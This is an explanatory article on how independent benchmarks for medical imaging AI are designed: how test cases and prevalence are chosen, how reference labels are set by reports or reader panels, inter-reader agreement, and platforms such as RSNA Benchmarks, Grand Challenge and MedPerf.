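# Independent benchmarking platforms for medical imaging AI: how test sets, submission formats and governance are designed

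## What is an independent benchmark for medical imaging AI, and why have one?

Medical imaging AI is software that analyses X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms and other images of the body, usually to help radiologists, the doctors who interpret them. A benchmark is a fixed set of cases with a defined task, reference answers and scoring rules, used to compare these systems. It is independent when the systems' developers have not seen the cases and someone else computes the scores. Radiology societies, universities and non-profit consortia run independent benchmarks, some as competitions with a closing date and some as permanent services.

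Suppose a company offers a hospital a system that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, and reports an AUC of 0.93 from tests on the company's own data. The AUC is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The hospital cannot tell whether this high score is reliable.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a model on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's hospital network. Pneumonia appeared on 34% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, and a network could tell which of the two an image came from more than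 99.9% of the time. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, without looking at any images, gave an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues then drew training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as at the training sites. When the rates differed tenfold, its score rose at the training sites but not in Indiana.

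### What the systems do and what a benchmark consists of

Medical imaging AI systems perform several tasks, and the form of their output depends on the task. Some classify a whole exam, for example by estimating the probability that it shows pneumonia. Others find a lesion and mark it with a box, or trace the outline of an organ or tumour so that a doctor can measure it. Newer ones write the report that a radiologist would otherwise dictate.

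Every benchmark has the same five parts: the cases, the task, the reference standard (the answer treated as correct for each case), the system's output, and a score that measures how well the output agrees with the reference standard. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) has all five, although it did not rank systems. The study used chest X-rays from 940 adults at three Turkish hospitals and one Bulgarian hospital. The system had to report whether each of seven findings was present and draw a box around any it detected. For the reference standard, radiologists looked for each finding on a CT scan from about the same date, then judged whether it was also visible on the X-ray.

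The two basic scores are sensitivity, the share of cases with the condition that the system flags, and specificity, the share of cases without it that the system does not flag. In the Basar study, 197 patients had a visible pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), and the system flagged 166 of them, a sensitivity of 84%. It did not flag 644 of the 743 patients without one, a specificity of 87%. Both figures depend on the operating point, the threshold above which the system's internal score counts as a positive finding. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms.

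A doctor can't judge how far to trust an alarm from sensitivity and specificity alone, because the answer also depends on prevalence, the share of cases that have the condition. Only 21 of the 940 patients had a visible pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The system found 19 of them and cleared 898 of the other 919, so its sensitivity was 90% and its specificity 98%, but 21 of its 40 alarms were false. In a clinic where one patient in 200 had a pneumothorax, about five in six alarms would be false at the same sensitivity and specificity.

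### Why a developer's own results are not enough

Developers choose which cases they test on, and this choice can inflate the results even if nobody cheats. The test cases may come from the hospitals that supplied the training data, for example, or the set may leave out blurred and awkward scans. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for published evidence on 173 imaging products that carried the CE mark, the certification that the European Union requires for sale. They found no peer-reviewed paper for about a third of the products. Of the 421 papers they added to an earlier review, 45% were independent of the vendor and 16% were prospective, meaning that researchers planned the study before collecting the cases. Companies must submit clinical evidence to obtain the CE mark, but that evidence is not public, so a hospital often has only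 the papers to go by.

Studies by different groups are also hard to compare. In RSNA's *Benchmarking AI in Radiology* (2026), a webinar of the Radiological Society of North America, Maggie Chung attributed this to differences in datasets, reference standards and metrics. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* illustrates how much the reference standard alone can matter. CT scans confirmed 3,573 abnormalities, but radiologists could see only 1,981 of them (55%) on the matching X-rays. The researchers calculated sensitivity using only the visible ones. If they had counted all 3,573, the same software would almost certainly have looked much worse. The two commercial tools in the study can be compared with each other because the researchers ran both on the same 1,707 X-rays. One tool was more sensitive for fractures, nodules and effusions, and the other was more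 specific for the same findings. A hospital could choose between them according to whether it was more concerned about missed disease or false alarms.

Diagnostic algorithms often do worse at a new hospital, as Zech's model did. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* reports a review by Alice Yu, Bahram Mohajer and John Eng of Johns Hopkins, who examined 86 algorithms that had been tested on outside data. More than 80% did worse on that data, and 24% did substantially worse. But in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, 77 studies allowed a direct comparison, and performance fell by only 6% on average, with a range from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. A hospital cannot know in advance where in that range its own result will fall. Even in the Basar study, which tested one product at one fixed threshold, sensitivity for pleural effusion ranged from 69% to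 91% across the four hospitals, though some of them had few positive cases and the researchers treated the differences as exploratory.

### The data-hugging argument

A developer may also hold the only data that could disprove its claim. Karpurapu, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this "data hugging" in *Data-hugging shields proprietary AI models from research that could disprove them*, and centre their case for independent benchmarks on it. Their example comes from wearable devices, but they apply the conclusion to medical AI in general.

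One reason to have an independent benchmark is that medical AI researchers often don't share their data or code. A review of 1,342 studies of AI in critical care found that 85% did not make their data available and 87% did not provide their code. Another reason is that some failures have come to light only after hospitals had started using the software. A widely used algorithm for predicting sepsis, made by the records company Epic, performed poorly when outside researchers tested it. Philips had to correct a heart-monitoring service that had failed to pass on alerts, a fault that contributed to two deaths and 109 injuries.

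Karpurapu and colleagues would most like to check Apple's claim that its watch detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, with very high accuracy. They cannot, because Apple's dataset is closed and no public dataset is comparable in size and quality. Accuracy on this task is also easy to inflate, since detection is simple on clean signals and a developer can leave out the noisy ones. Karpurapu and colleagues therefore turned to another Apple claim that public data might test. Apple's researchers had predicted a wearer's age from the watch's pulse signal, which it records by shining light into the skin, with an average error of 3.2 years, and 2.89 years in later work. Other groups had errors of seven to ten years. Whether the age result held up would be some evidence for or against the heart-rhythm result.

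Karpurapu and colleagues tried to predict age from the pulse recordings of 170,624 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. They first used the stiffness of the arteries, a known marker of ageing that can be calculated from the pulse wave. Stiffness rises with age, but it varies so widely among people of the same age that a quarter of 40-year-olds have stiffer arteries than the typical 50-year-old. Predictions from stiffness alone were off by 6.8 years on average, compared with 6.98 years when guessing the average age for everybody. Two neural networks reduced the error to 5.97 and 5.24 years.

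The better of Karpurapu and colleagues' networks cut the error by a quarter compared with guessing the mean, so they undersell it when they call their results only marginally better. Their test also differs from Apple's in ways they acknowledge. The UK Biobank has a brief finger recording from each person at rest, mostly aged 40 to 70, whereas Apple had wrist recordings over as long as three years from adults of all ages. Later work has not settled the matter. In *Physiological Waveform Features Based Aging Clocks Associate with Cardiovascular Disease*, published in November 2026, a model of the pulse signal misestimated age by 5.9 years on average across ages 18 to 90, but the researchers judged a direct comparison with Apple's figure infeasible because the two groups had used different kinds of recording. The step from age to heart rhythm is even weaker, since Karpurapu and colleagues themselves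 call these "totally different problems". Their experiment therefore does not show that Apple is wrong, but it does support their main complaint that nobody outside Apple can check.

They propose a small number of large, carefully built public datasets and independent platforms to run the tests. They would start with common deadly diseases that doctors can catch early using data that hospitals or devices already collect. Mammography is one of their two leading examples, because nearly every large medical centre holds mammograms but academic researchers mostly cannot get them. They cite as a precedent the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which by their account has tested vendors' speaker and face recognition software since 1996. That institute, the Food and Drug Administration or an independent consortium could do the same for medical AI. It could report results separately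 for different groups of patients and renew the data regularly so that developers do not tune their systems to a fixed test.

They also want ethics boards to require a plan for sharing data and to ask whether it is fair to enrol patients in a study that no one can reproduce. They blame American privacy law for letting records companies keep large datasets to themselves.

Public datasets help outsiders check a claim such as Apple's. But developers can also train on them, and a score on them is then weak evidence of performance on new patients. A fair comparison of products therefore needs unreleased cases. Most of the platforms below are attempts to combine public and unreleased data.

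### From contests to standing tests

Shared tests in medical imaging began among academics. The MICCAI Society is the main research society for medical image computing. At its annual conference in 2007, organisers gave teams the same scans, asked them to outline the liver or a small structure deep in the brain, and scored every outline in the same way. Challenges, which are benchmarks run as competitions with a timetable, rules and a ranking, soon became a regular part of the conference. Grand Challenge, a website run from Radboud University Medical Center in Nijmegen, grew out of them and now offers image archives, studies in which experts annotate cases, and a service that runs algorithms.

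The radiology societies' contests drew many more entrants. The task in the RSNA's first contest, in 2017, was to estimate a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, and it drew more than 700 entries, according to RSNA's *AI Challenges Fuel Innovation Beyond the Leaderboard*. From 2018 the society ran contests on Kaggle, Google's website for data science competitions, covering pneumonia, blood clots in the lung, neck fractures and abdominal injuries. Many entrants had never worked with medical images. The datasets stayed available after each contest, and the winners released their code. Felipe Kitamura, whose team came third in 2017, later tested the team's model on children at a hospital in Brazil, where it did well.

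The tools that reached the clinic were more modest. Ian Pan, who won the 2018 pneumonia contest, told the RSNA that the algorithms mostly targeted one urgent finding, which makes them useful for sorting a radiologist's queue and little else. The society's 2026 contest covers several knee abnormalities, and it plans an abdominal challenge meant to serve as a lasting benchmark.

Such contests continue on a large scale. Xinhua's *让算法从赛场走向诊室* (2026) describes a Chinese competition, organised by the national health insurance authority and the Guangxi regional government, in which 1,332 teams worked on eight tracks built from anonymised patient data. Besides finding disease, entrants had to help insurance auditors spot suspect images. One finalist's system flags scans that look spliced, duplicated or non-human.

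Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, do not fit the older contest format, in which organizers release training data for one question. A general-purpose model is already trained and will attempt any question about any image. *Radiology AI Leaderboard*, by Li and Chong, described an early platform for such models when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were current. Li and Chong had radiologists evaluate 19 models and found that results on radiology tasks differed substantially from those on general benchmarks. ReXrank, from Pranav Rajpurkar's group at Harvard Medical School, followed in 2024 with a leaderboard for models that write chest X-ray reports.

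The Healthcare AI Challenge, which the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham set up with the American College of Radiology and several universities, relies on clinicians' judgement. Verified professionals pick a task, such as drafting a report, and rate how well each model does it, and their ratings are used in a public ranking, according to Mass General Brigham's *Collaborative of Prominent Academic Institutions Launches Groundbreaking Healthcare AI Challenge*. One round in 2025 collected 2,840 blinded evaluations from 113 radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai highlights AI challenge results*, though the news came from a company whose model had taken part.

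RSNA Benchmarks, a community project with the RSNA, aims to provide multi-hospital tests for the same kind of model. Its first dataset, published in January 2026, has 200 chest X-ray studies, 100 public and 100 held back. In spring 2026 the project's website still marked model evaluation as "coming soon" and listed an abdominal CT benchmark as its next project.

Hospitals often cannot release patient data, so the MedPerf platform, first set out in *MedPerf* (2021), sends the model to the hospital instead, tests it there and collects only the results. MLCommons, the industry and academic consortium behind the platform, calls this federated evaluation. The developer still has to trust the hospital with its model. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports a version from August 2026 that runs in an isolated computing environment and exposes neither the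 patient data nor the model's code.

In the table, a result submission is a file of outputs that participants produce on their own computers. An algorithm submission is the system itself, usually in a container, which packages the program with everything it needs to run on another machine. Synapse and Codabench are general research platforms that also host imaging challenges.

| Platform | Who runs it | What participants submit | What stays hidden | Contest or standing test |
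|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge | Radboud University Medical Center; each challenge has its own organisers | Results or an algorithm, as the organisers choose | The answers; with algorithm submission, usually the images too | Mostly contests, many with a leaderboard that stays open |
| Kaggle with the RSNA | Google provides the site; the RSNA provides cases and task | Results in the early contests, code that Kaggle runs in later ones | The answers; in later contests the final test images too | One-off contests, with a new task each time |
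| Synapse | Sage Bionetworks, a US non-profit; each challenge has its own organisers | Results or a container | The answers, and the images if the organisers so decide | Mostly contests, some of them yearly |
| Codabench | An open-source project led from Université Paris-Saclay; anyone can set up a benchmark | Results or code | Whatever the organisers decide | Either |
| ReXrank | Rajpurkar's group at Harvard Medical School | A report-writing model, which the group runs | Images and reports of a private test set; other test sets are public | Standing test |
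| RSNA Benchmarks | A volunteer community with the RSNA | No route for submissions as of spring 2026 | 100 of the 200 chest X-ray studies | Standing test, in preparation |
| Healthcare AI Challenge | Mass General Brigham with the American College of Radiology and university partners | A model, whose answers clinicians rate | Which model gave an answer, from the clinicians who rate it | A series of events with a running ranking |
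| MedPerf | MLCommons | A model in a container, which runs at the hospitals | Patient data; in the 2026 secure version, the model's code too | Standing platform for many benchmarks |

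## How are the test cases chosen?

A score measures how a system did on one set of cases, so the choice of cases largely determines what the score can mean. Organisers choose which hospitals and scanners the images come from, which patients to include, how common each disease is in the set, how hard the cases are and how many are normal. The same system can score very differently on two sets, even when the task is the same and the labels are equally careful.

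### Hospitals, scanners and patients

Images from several hospitals test whether a system works on equipment and patients unlike those in its training data. Basar and colleagues, whose chest X-ray product did better at some of their four hospitals than at others, suggest that the difference could come from patient mix, how common the abnormalities were, detector make, image processing, or whether the machine was portable or fixed. They could not tell which mattered. A test set that varies all these factors at once can show that a system performs unevenly, but it can't identify the cause.

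The label "multi-centre" can mean two sites or more than twenty. *A Multi-Center Benchmark for Abdominal Disease Diagnosis and Report Generation* (Elbakry, 2026) used two. The first supplied 1,085 CT scans, of which 760 were for training and 219 for testing, and the second supplied 169 scans for an outside test. Testing at one outside hospital can show that a system does not transfer, but a good result there is weak evidence that it will work at a third. RSNA's 2023 contest on abdominal injuries used over 4,000 CT scans from 23 sites in 14 countries, according to Health Imaging's *RSNA announces winners of abdominal trauma AI challenge*. For its 2026 contest, RSNA gathered more than 5,000 knee MRI exams from 16 sites to train entrants' systems.

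Testing at many hospitals also lets organisers see where a system does worst. In *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025), researchers ran algorithms that outline brain tumours on data at 32 institutions. The algorithms did well on average, but the worst results revealed failures that occurred only on particular data. A hospital that saw only the average would not know that the software might fail there.

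### Prevalence

Suppose a system has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and organisers test it on 1,000 scans, half of which show the disease. It flags 450 of the 500 diseased scans and 50 of the 500 healthy ones, so 90% of its alarms are right. A clinic then uses the same system on 1,000 patients, 10 of whom have the disease. It flags 9 of those 10 and 99 of the 990 healthy patients, so only 9 of its 108 alarms, or about 8%, are right.

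The share of alarms that are right is the positive predictive value, and the general formula is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

Studies submitted for regulatory approval usually have a disease prevalence of about 50%, mainly because a lower figure would require a much larger sample, according to Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) in *ESR Essentials*, a guide from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics. They advise radiologists to calculate predictive values for their own patients. They also warn against using accuracy, the share of all cases that a system gets right. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, software that classifies every patient as healthy is 99% accurate.

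A change in prevalence can also make a system's threshold unsuitable and its predicted probabilities inaccurate. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examined this on 30 medical classification tasks. As the gap between prevalence in development and in use changed, the researchers measured how far the predicted probabilities drifted from the true frequencies, how far the threshold was from the best one, and how well the test scores reflected performance on the new population. They proposed using an estimate of prevalence at the new site to adjust the system without newly labelled cases.

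Organisers can instead build realistic prevalence into the scoring, as RARE25, a challenge at the 2025 MICCAI conference, did for endoscopy images. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. The patients have Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. Doctors examine them regularly for neoplasia, the abnormal growth that comes before or with cancer. Far fewer than 1% of them develop cancer in a given year.

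The hidden test set had 23,176 images without neoplasia and 3,232 with it, from 12 medical centres. This prevalence of 12% was still much too high, so for scoring the organisers kept every normal image and randomly sampled one neoplasia image for every 100 normal ones. They repeated the draw 1,000 times and reported median scores, including the positive predictive value when a system's threshold was set to catch 90% of the neoplasia.

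Eleven teams finished RARE25. Several of their systems separated diseased from normal images well, but most had low predictive values. With 100 normal images for every one with neoplasia, a system that detects 90% of the neoplasia can wrongly flag at most 0.9% of the normal images if at least half its alarms are to be correct. RARE25 was less realistic in the equipment it covered, since all the images came from one endoscopy system.

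### Routine cases and rare ones

A routine test set consists of cases collected as they arrive, such as every chest X-ray from an emergency department over some months or a random sample of them. Its mix of cases matches that of the clinic it came from, so evaluators can use it to estimate how many alarms the AI would raise there and how many would be false.

Rare diseases are difficult to test for because a sample of patients may include very few cases. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* cites an emergency sample in which 4 of 346 chest X-rays showed a pneumothorax. The AI found three of them, a sensitivity of 75%, but with only four cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. In another group of emergency patients, in *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs*, the rate of pneumothorax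 was 0.38%. At that rate, organisers would need about 26,000 X-rays to collect 100 pneumothoraces, and experts would have to read all of the X-rays to identify them. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* gives this reading burden as the reason researchers test rare findings on enriched sets, to which they have added extra diseased cases.

The RSNA's chest X-ray benchmark deliberately overrepresents rare and complex cases. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), Wei, Flanders and colleagues started from 13,735 studies and used language models to pick out likely findings from the radiologists' reports. They drew 1,000 studies that appeared to have at least one of 12 findings, such as a lung mass or fluid around the lung, and narrowed these to 381 whose labels at least two of three radiologists fully accepted.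 They kept all 123 of these studies that had a less common finding, then added the 77 with the most findings from the rest. They argue that rare and complex cases are the most informative for evaluating models.

As a result, none of the 200 studies is normal, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a model reports disease in a healthy chest. Of the 200 patients, 169 were already in hospital when they had the X-ray, and an outpatient clinic would see a different mix of patients.

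RSNA's description of its 2026 webinar distinguishes between the two kinds of set. Rare, difficult or "board-style" cases, like those in radiologists' qualifying exams, may expose a model's limitations and the ways it fails. A large set of routine cases may better estimate its performance in the clinic and its effect on clinical work. A model that gets 60% of board-style cases right might do far better on routine cases, but the 60% can't be used to estimate how much better. Routine sets can also hide dangerous gaps. *Rethinking AI Benchmarks in Radiology*, a summary of a 2026 article by Lin, Yang, Shih and Peng, points out that common conditions dominate sets with a natural mix, so a model can do well overall while failing on uncommon ones. Lin and colleagues want special sets of rare cases, and minimum scores for the most serious conditions.

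Organisers can sometimes get the advantages of both by enriching a set and then correcting for it. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, researchers took a mammography set with extra cancers and gave the healthy women more weight, so that the proportions matched real screening. The results were statistically similar to those from a full cohort, at much lower cost, but the researchers say the data collection must be rigorous. The correction changes how much each group counts, so the cancers and healthy cases in the set must still resemble those in the clinic. It could not work for the RSNA's chest X-ray set, which has no healthy cases to reweight.

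### The RSNA CT Abdomen Benchmark

RSNA has published a plan for a benchmark of emergency abdominal CT that sets quotas for nearly all of these choices. RSNA says it wants a dataset that "faithfully represents the clinical reality of emergency abdominal imaging" and avoids cherry-picked teaching cases. In *Our Mission*, it promises that all the project's datasets will be representative of real clinical populations.

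The benchmark has ten categories, which the plan calls diagnoses. One is "normal", meaning no acute disease in the abdomen. The others are:

- abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery
- appendicitis
- cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder, along with other gallbladder and bile duct disease
- diverticulitis, inflamed pouches in the wall of the bowel
- free air, a sign that the stomach or bowel has a hole in it
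- haemoperitoneum, bleeding into the abdomen
- hydronephrosis, a kidney swollen because urine cannot drain
- pancreatitis
- small bowel obstruction

A case can have more than one diagnosis. Each participating hospital contributes at least four cases per diagnosis, two easy and two hard, for a minimum of 40 cases. Every case also gets a difficulty score from 1 to 10. At that minimum, 5 to 40 hospitals would contribute 200 to 1,600 cases. The organisers would prefer 500 to 1,000, which would take 13 to 25 hospitals. Half the cases will be public, for development, and half will be private, for official scoring.

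| Hospitals | All cases | Private cases | Private cases per diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 100 | 10 |
| 13 | 520 | 260 | 26 |
| 25 | 1,000 | 500 | 50 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 800 | 80 |

*The table assumes that every hospital sends exactly its minimum, that each case counts towards one diagnosis, and that the split is even within each diagnosis.*

The plan is realistic in some ways: the scans are real, they come from many hospitals with different scanners and protocols, and patients can have two diseases at once. The proportions are unrealistic, because no emergency department sees nine diseases equally often. At the minimum quotas, each diagnosis makes up a tenth of the set, as do the normal scans, so nine patients in ten have one of the nine diseases. In the emergency chest X-rays mentioned above, the share of patients with a given finding ranged from 0.38% for pneumothorax to 14.29%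 for lung opacity. If a system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for one of the nine diseases, half its alarms will be correct on the benchmark, where the disease has a prevalence of 10%. Where one patient in a hundred has the disease, only about 8% of its alarms will be correct.

Difficulty has the same problem. If a system finds 98% of the easy cases of appendicitis and 70% of the hard ones, its sensitivity on the benchmark will be 84%, because half the cases are hard by design. In a hospital where a tenth of the cases are hard, it would be about 95%. The difficulty labels allow the organisers to report results for easy and hard cases separately, and a hospital that knew its own share of hard cases could then estimate the system's sensitivity there. But the plan gives no rule for telling an easy case from a hard one, so hospitals may classify them differently.

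The small number of normal scans also matters, because healthy patients are a major source of false alarms in practice. The private half has 25 normal scans, and a system could clear all of them and still raise false alarms on about one in nine normal scans in the long run.

The main score will be the average of ten AUCs, one for each diagnosis against all the others. Prevalence does not directly affect an AUC, so the quotas distort comparisons between models less than they distort forecasts of false alarms. The mix of cases still has some effect. For appendicitis, eight of the nine other categories are diseases, so the system mostly has to tell appendicitis from other illnesses and only occasionally from a normal abdomen. The secondary scores, including plain accuracy on the main diagnosis, depend more on the mix.

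If every hospital sends the same number of cases of each diagnosis, a system cannot raise its score by recognising the hospital, as Zech's pneumonia model could. But equal quotas also remove the differences in prevalence between hospitals, which the plan lists among the kinds of diversity to include. Because the quotas are minimums, hospitals could send extra cases in their natural proportions, but the minimums already add up to the published totals of 200 and 1,600.

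The plan also doesn't specify whether the public and private halves will come from different hospitals. If organisers split each hospital's cases between the two, a developer who trains on the public half will have seen images from every hospital in the private half. Zech's model did worse at an unfamiliar hospital than on new patients from familiar ones, and this split would test only the easier situation, new patients from familiar hospitals. It would also leave each hospital with about 20 private cases, two per diagnosis, which is far too few to show where a system fails.

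Some patients fit none of the ten categories. For example, a patient whose bowel has lost its blood supply is an emergency but fits neither "normal" nor any of the nine diseases. RSNA's *What is The Map* describes a chart of 848 diagnoses and notes that only a small fraction have rigorous multi-centre benchmark data. The chart also colours the benchmarked diagnoses by AI accuracy, but these figures are so far estimates of how hard the images are to read. The project plans to replace them with measured results.

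The plan schedules hospital recruitment, data collection and labelling for 2026, pilot tests for 2026 and 2027, and public release for 2027. In May 2026 the project's website still described the CT benchmark as its first, while RSNA's *Ways to get involved* listed the participating hospitals as "to be announced". At RSNA's July webinar, George Shih presented the chest X-ray set as the working group's early benchmark and the abdomen as a future project, along with the brain and the musculoskeletal system. RSNA does not appear to have changed the quotas or the 2027 date since the spring.

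### What organisers have chosen so far

Most challenges have used fewer than five hospitals. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) surveyed more than 240 challenges held between 2018 and 2023, with 458 tasks in total. The team searched the platforms Grand Challenge, Kaggle and DREAM, and the websites of the main conferences, including the RSNA's. Two people independently recorded the details of each challenge, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements.

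The median task used data from one centre and two imaging devices. The mean number of centres was six, because a few tasks used many more, up to 500. The median test set had 102 cases. At a natural prevalence of one in a hundred, a set of that size would contain about one diseased case, which helps to explain why organisers enrich test sets with diseased cases. Small test sets also make rankings less stable.

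Seventy per cent of tasks used data from the United States, 16% from China, 13% from Germany, and 10% each from the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. A task can use data from several countries, so the figures overlap. South America supplied data for 1.3% of tasks and Africa for 1.0%, although Africa has about 17% of the world's people. A high score on most of these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a model will perform well in a hospital in Lagos or Lima.

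MRI was the most common type of imaging, used in 35% of tasks, followed by CT at 21%. Reinke and colleagues compared the tasks with the MRI, CT and ultrasound scans that older adults in the US had in 2016. MRI made up 13% of those scans but 58% of the challenge tasks that used one of the three, while ultrasound made up 47% of the scans and 7% of the tasks. They treat the comparison as illustrative, since it covers one country and only three types of imaging. Still, a clinic that relies on ultrasound will find few relevant tasks. The brain was the subject of 30% of tasks, which Reinke and colleagues attribute to existing large open collections of brain scans rather than to medical need. They suspect that organisers often choose problems that are easy to measure.

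For many challenges, outsiders cannot check who the patients were. Reinke and colleagues, relying on public documents, found information on age for only 26% of tasks and a sufficiently detailed age distribution for only 5%. Information on sex was available for 30%. Organisers did not report how they had selected cases for 49% of tasks, or the type of scanner for 43%. Some organisers may have had the information without publishing it, but outsiders still could not tell whether a model that did well on an unknown mix of ages might do badly on children or the very old.

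Reinke and colleagues are updating BIAS, the reporting guideline for medical imaging challenges. They propose asking organisers to report how representative their data are, patients' demographic and clinical characteristics, and anything else about the cases that might distort the results.

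## Who decides the right answer for each case?

After choosing their cases, organisers must settle the right answer for each one. They can take it from the radiologist's original report, ask a panel of readers to look at the images again, or use evidence from outside the image, such as a biopsy or the patient's later history.

The source of the reference labels can change which model ranks first. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, had two consultant radiologists label 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge hospitals twice, once from the images alone and once from the reports alone. A senior radiologist settled their disagreements about the images. When the researchers scored a range of models against both sets of labels, the rankings differed, and for some findings the best model under one set did badly under the other. They used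 AUC, which does not depend on how common a finding is, so the difference in positive rates between the two sets cannot by itself explain the change. The radiologist who writes a report knows why the doctor ordered the X-ray and often knows the patient's history, so a careful reader who sees only the image may reach a different answer.

### Labels taken from reports

Radiology reports are the easiest source of labels, because nearly every scan already has one. Software has to extract the labels from the free text. According to *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation* (Flanders, Wang and colleagues, 2025), this used to require training a language model for each new task, but a large language model now needs only a suitable prompt.

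The older software made many mistakes. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked the labels of 120 images from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays. One disputed 58 of the labels and the other 49. At least one objected on 71 images, and in 61 cases the original report supported the objection (the count is approximate because the study's categories add up to 74, not 71). In most disputes, then, the original report was right and the software had misread it, for instance by overlooking a "no" in front of a finding.

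Newer language models do better. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 reports from CT-RATE, a public set of chest CT scans, for 18 kinds of abnormality. Its labels matched the original ones 96.4% of the time overall but only 79.4% of the time for lymphadenopathy, or enlarged lymph nodes. Radiologists reviewed a sample of the disputed lymphadenopathy labels and sided with GPT-5.4 in 91 of 99. Some reports mentioned only tiny lymph nodes, which the original labels had counted as disease. When radiologists labelled 100 reports by hand, a majority vote among three language models matched their labels more closely than GPT-5.4 alone or the original labels did.

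But the radiologists in that study checked the labels against the reports without looking at the scans. Even labels extracted perfectly from a report leave out whatever the reporting radiologist missed.

### Panels of readers

In a majority vote, each reader labels a case alone and the most common answer becomes the label. In a consensus procedure, the readers discuss the case until they agree. Adjudication settles cases on which readers disagree, often by passing them to a senior radiologist or one of the organisers. Many panels combine these methods, starting with independent readings and discussing or adjudicating only the disputed cases.

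Discussion brings out reasons that a vote doesn't, but its results are harder to reproduce. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), a radiologist and two trainees separately graded 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, then met to discuss the ones they disagreed on. Some images that had received the same three grades independently were given different final grades after discussion.

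The RSNA assigns at least three readers to each test case in its contests and plans triple review for its abdominal CT benchmark. It tolerates some errors in the training labels but wants more accurate labels for the test cases used to rank entrants, as Kitamura, Prevedello and Colak (2024) explain in *Lessons Learned in Building Expertly Annotated Multi-Institution Datasets*. Prospective readers first label a pilot batch of 10 to 20 cases, and the organisers retrain those whose labels aren't accurate enough.

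For the bone age contest, the organisers averaged the estimates of six radiologists. The winning model's mean error was about four months against that average and more than four months against each individual radiologist. Kitamura and colleagues take this as a sign that the average was more accurate than any one radiologist. Averaging cancels out individual mistakes but would preserve a bias that all six shared.

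Combining readers' answers can also cause problems. In the pneumonia contest, the organisers defined the correct box on each test image as the area where the readers' boxes overlapped. This made the test boxes smaller than the training boxes, each drawn by a single reader, and entrants had to adjust for the difference to get the top scores.

The voting rule matters as much as the number of readers. Suppose each reader spots 80% of real injuries, wrongly marks 5% of uninjured scans as injured, and makes mistakes independently of the others.

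| Rule for labelling a scan as injured | Injured scans labelled correctly | Uninjured scans labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| One reader marks it | 80% | 5% |
| Either of two readers marks it | 96% | 10% |
| Both of two readers mark it | 64% | 0.3% |
| At least two of three readers mark it | 90% | 0.7% |

In practice readers tend to miss the same subtle injuries, so extra readers help less than the table suggests.

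### Cohen's kappa

Organisers usually report how well their readers agreed, as a guide to how far to trust the labels. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two readers gave the same answer, but some of that agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two readers would agree if each kept their own rate of positive calls but assigned them at random. If the first reader calls a share *a* of cases positive and the second a share *b*, chance agreement is *a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*). Kappa is 1 when the readers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

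Two readers who agree on 90 of 100 cases can have very different kappas, depending on how common the finding is.

| | Each calls half the cases positive | Each calls a tenth positive |
|---|---|---|
| Both call it positive | 45 | 5 |
| Only the first does | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second does | 5 | 5 |
| Both call it negative | 45 | 85 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 |
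| Kappa | (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80 | (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44 |

When positives are rare, most of the agreement concerns cases that both readers find normal. In the right-hand column, raw agreement is 90%, but both readers saw the finding in only five of the 15 cases where at least one did. Kappa also depends on prevalence, so it is risky to compare kappas between sets in which a finding is common and sets in which it is rare.

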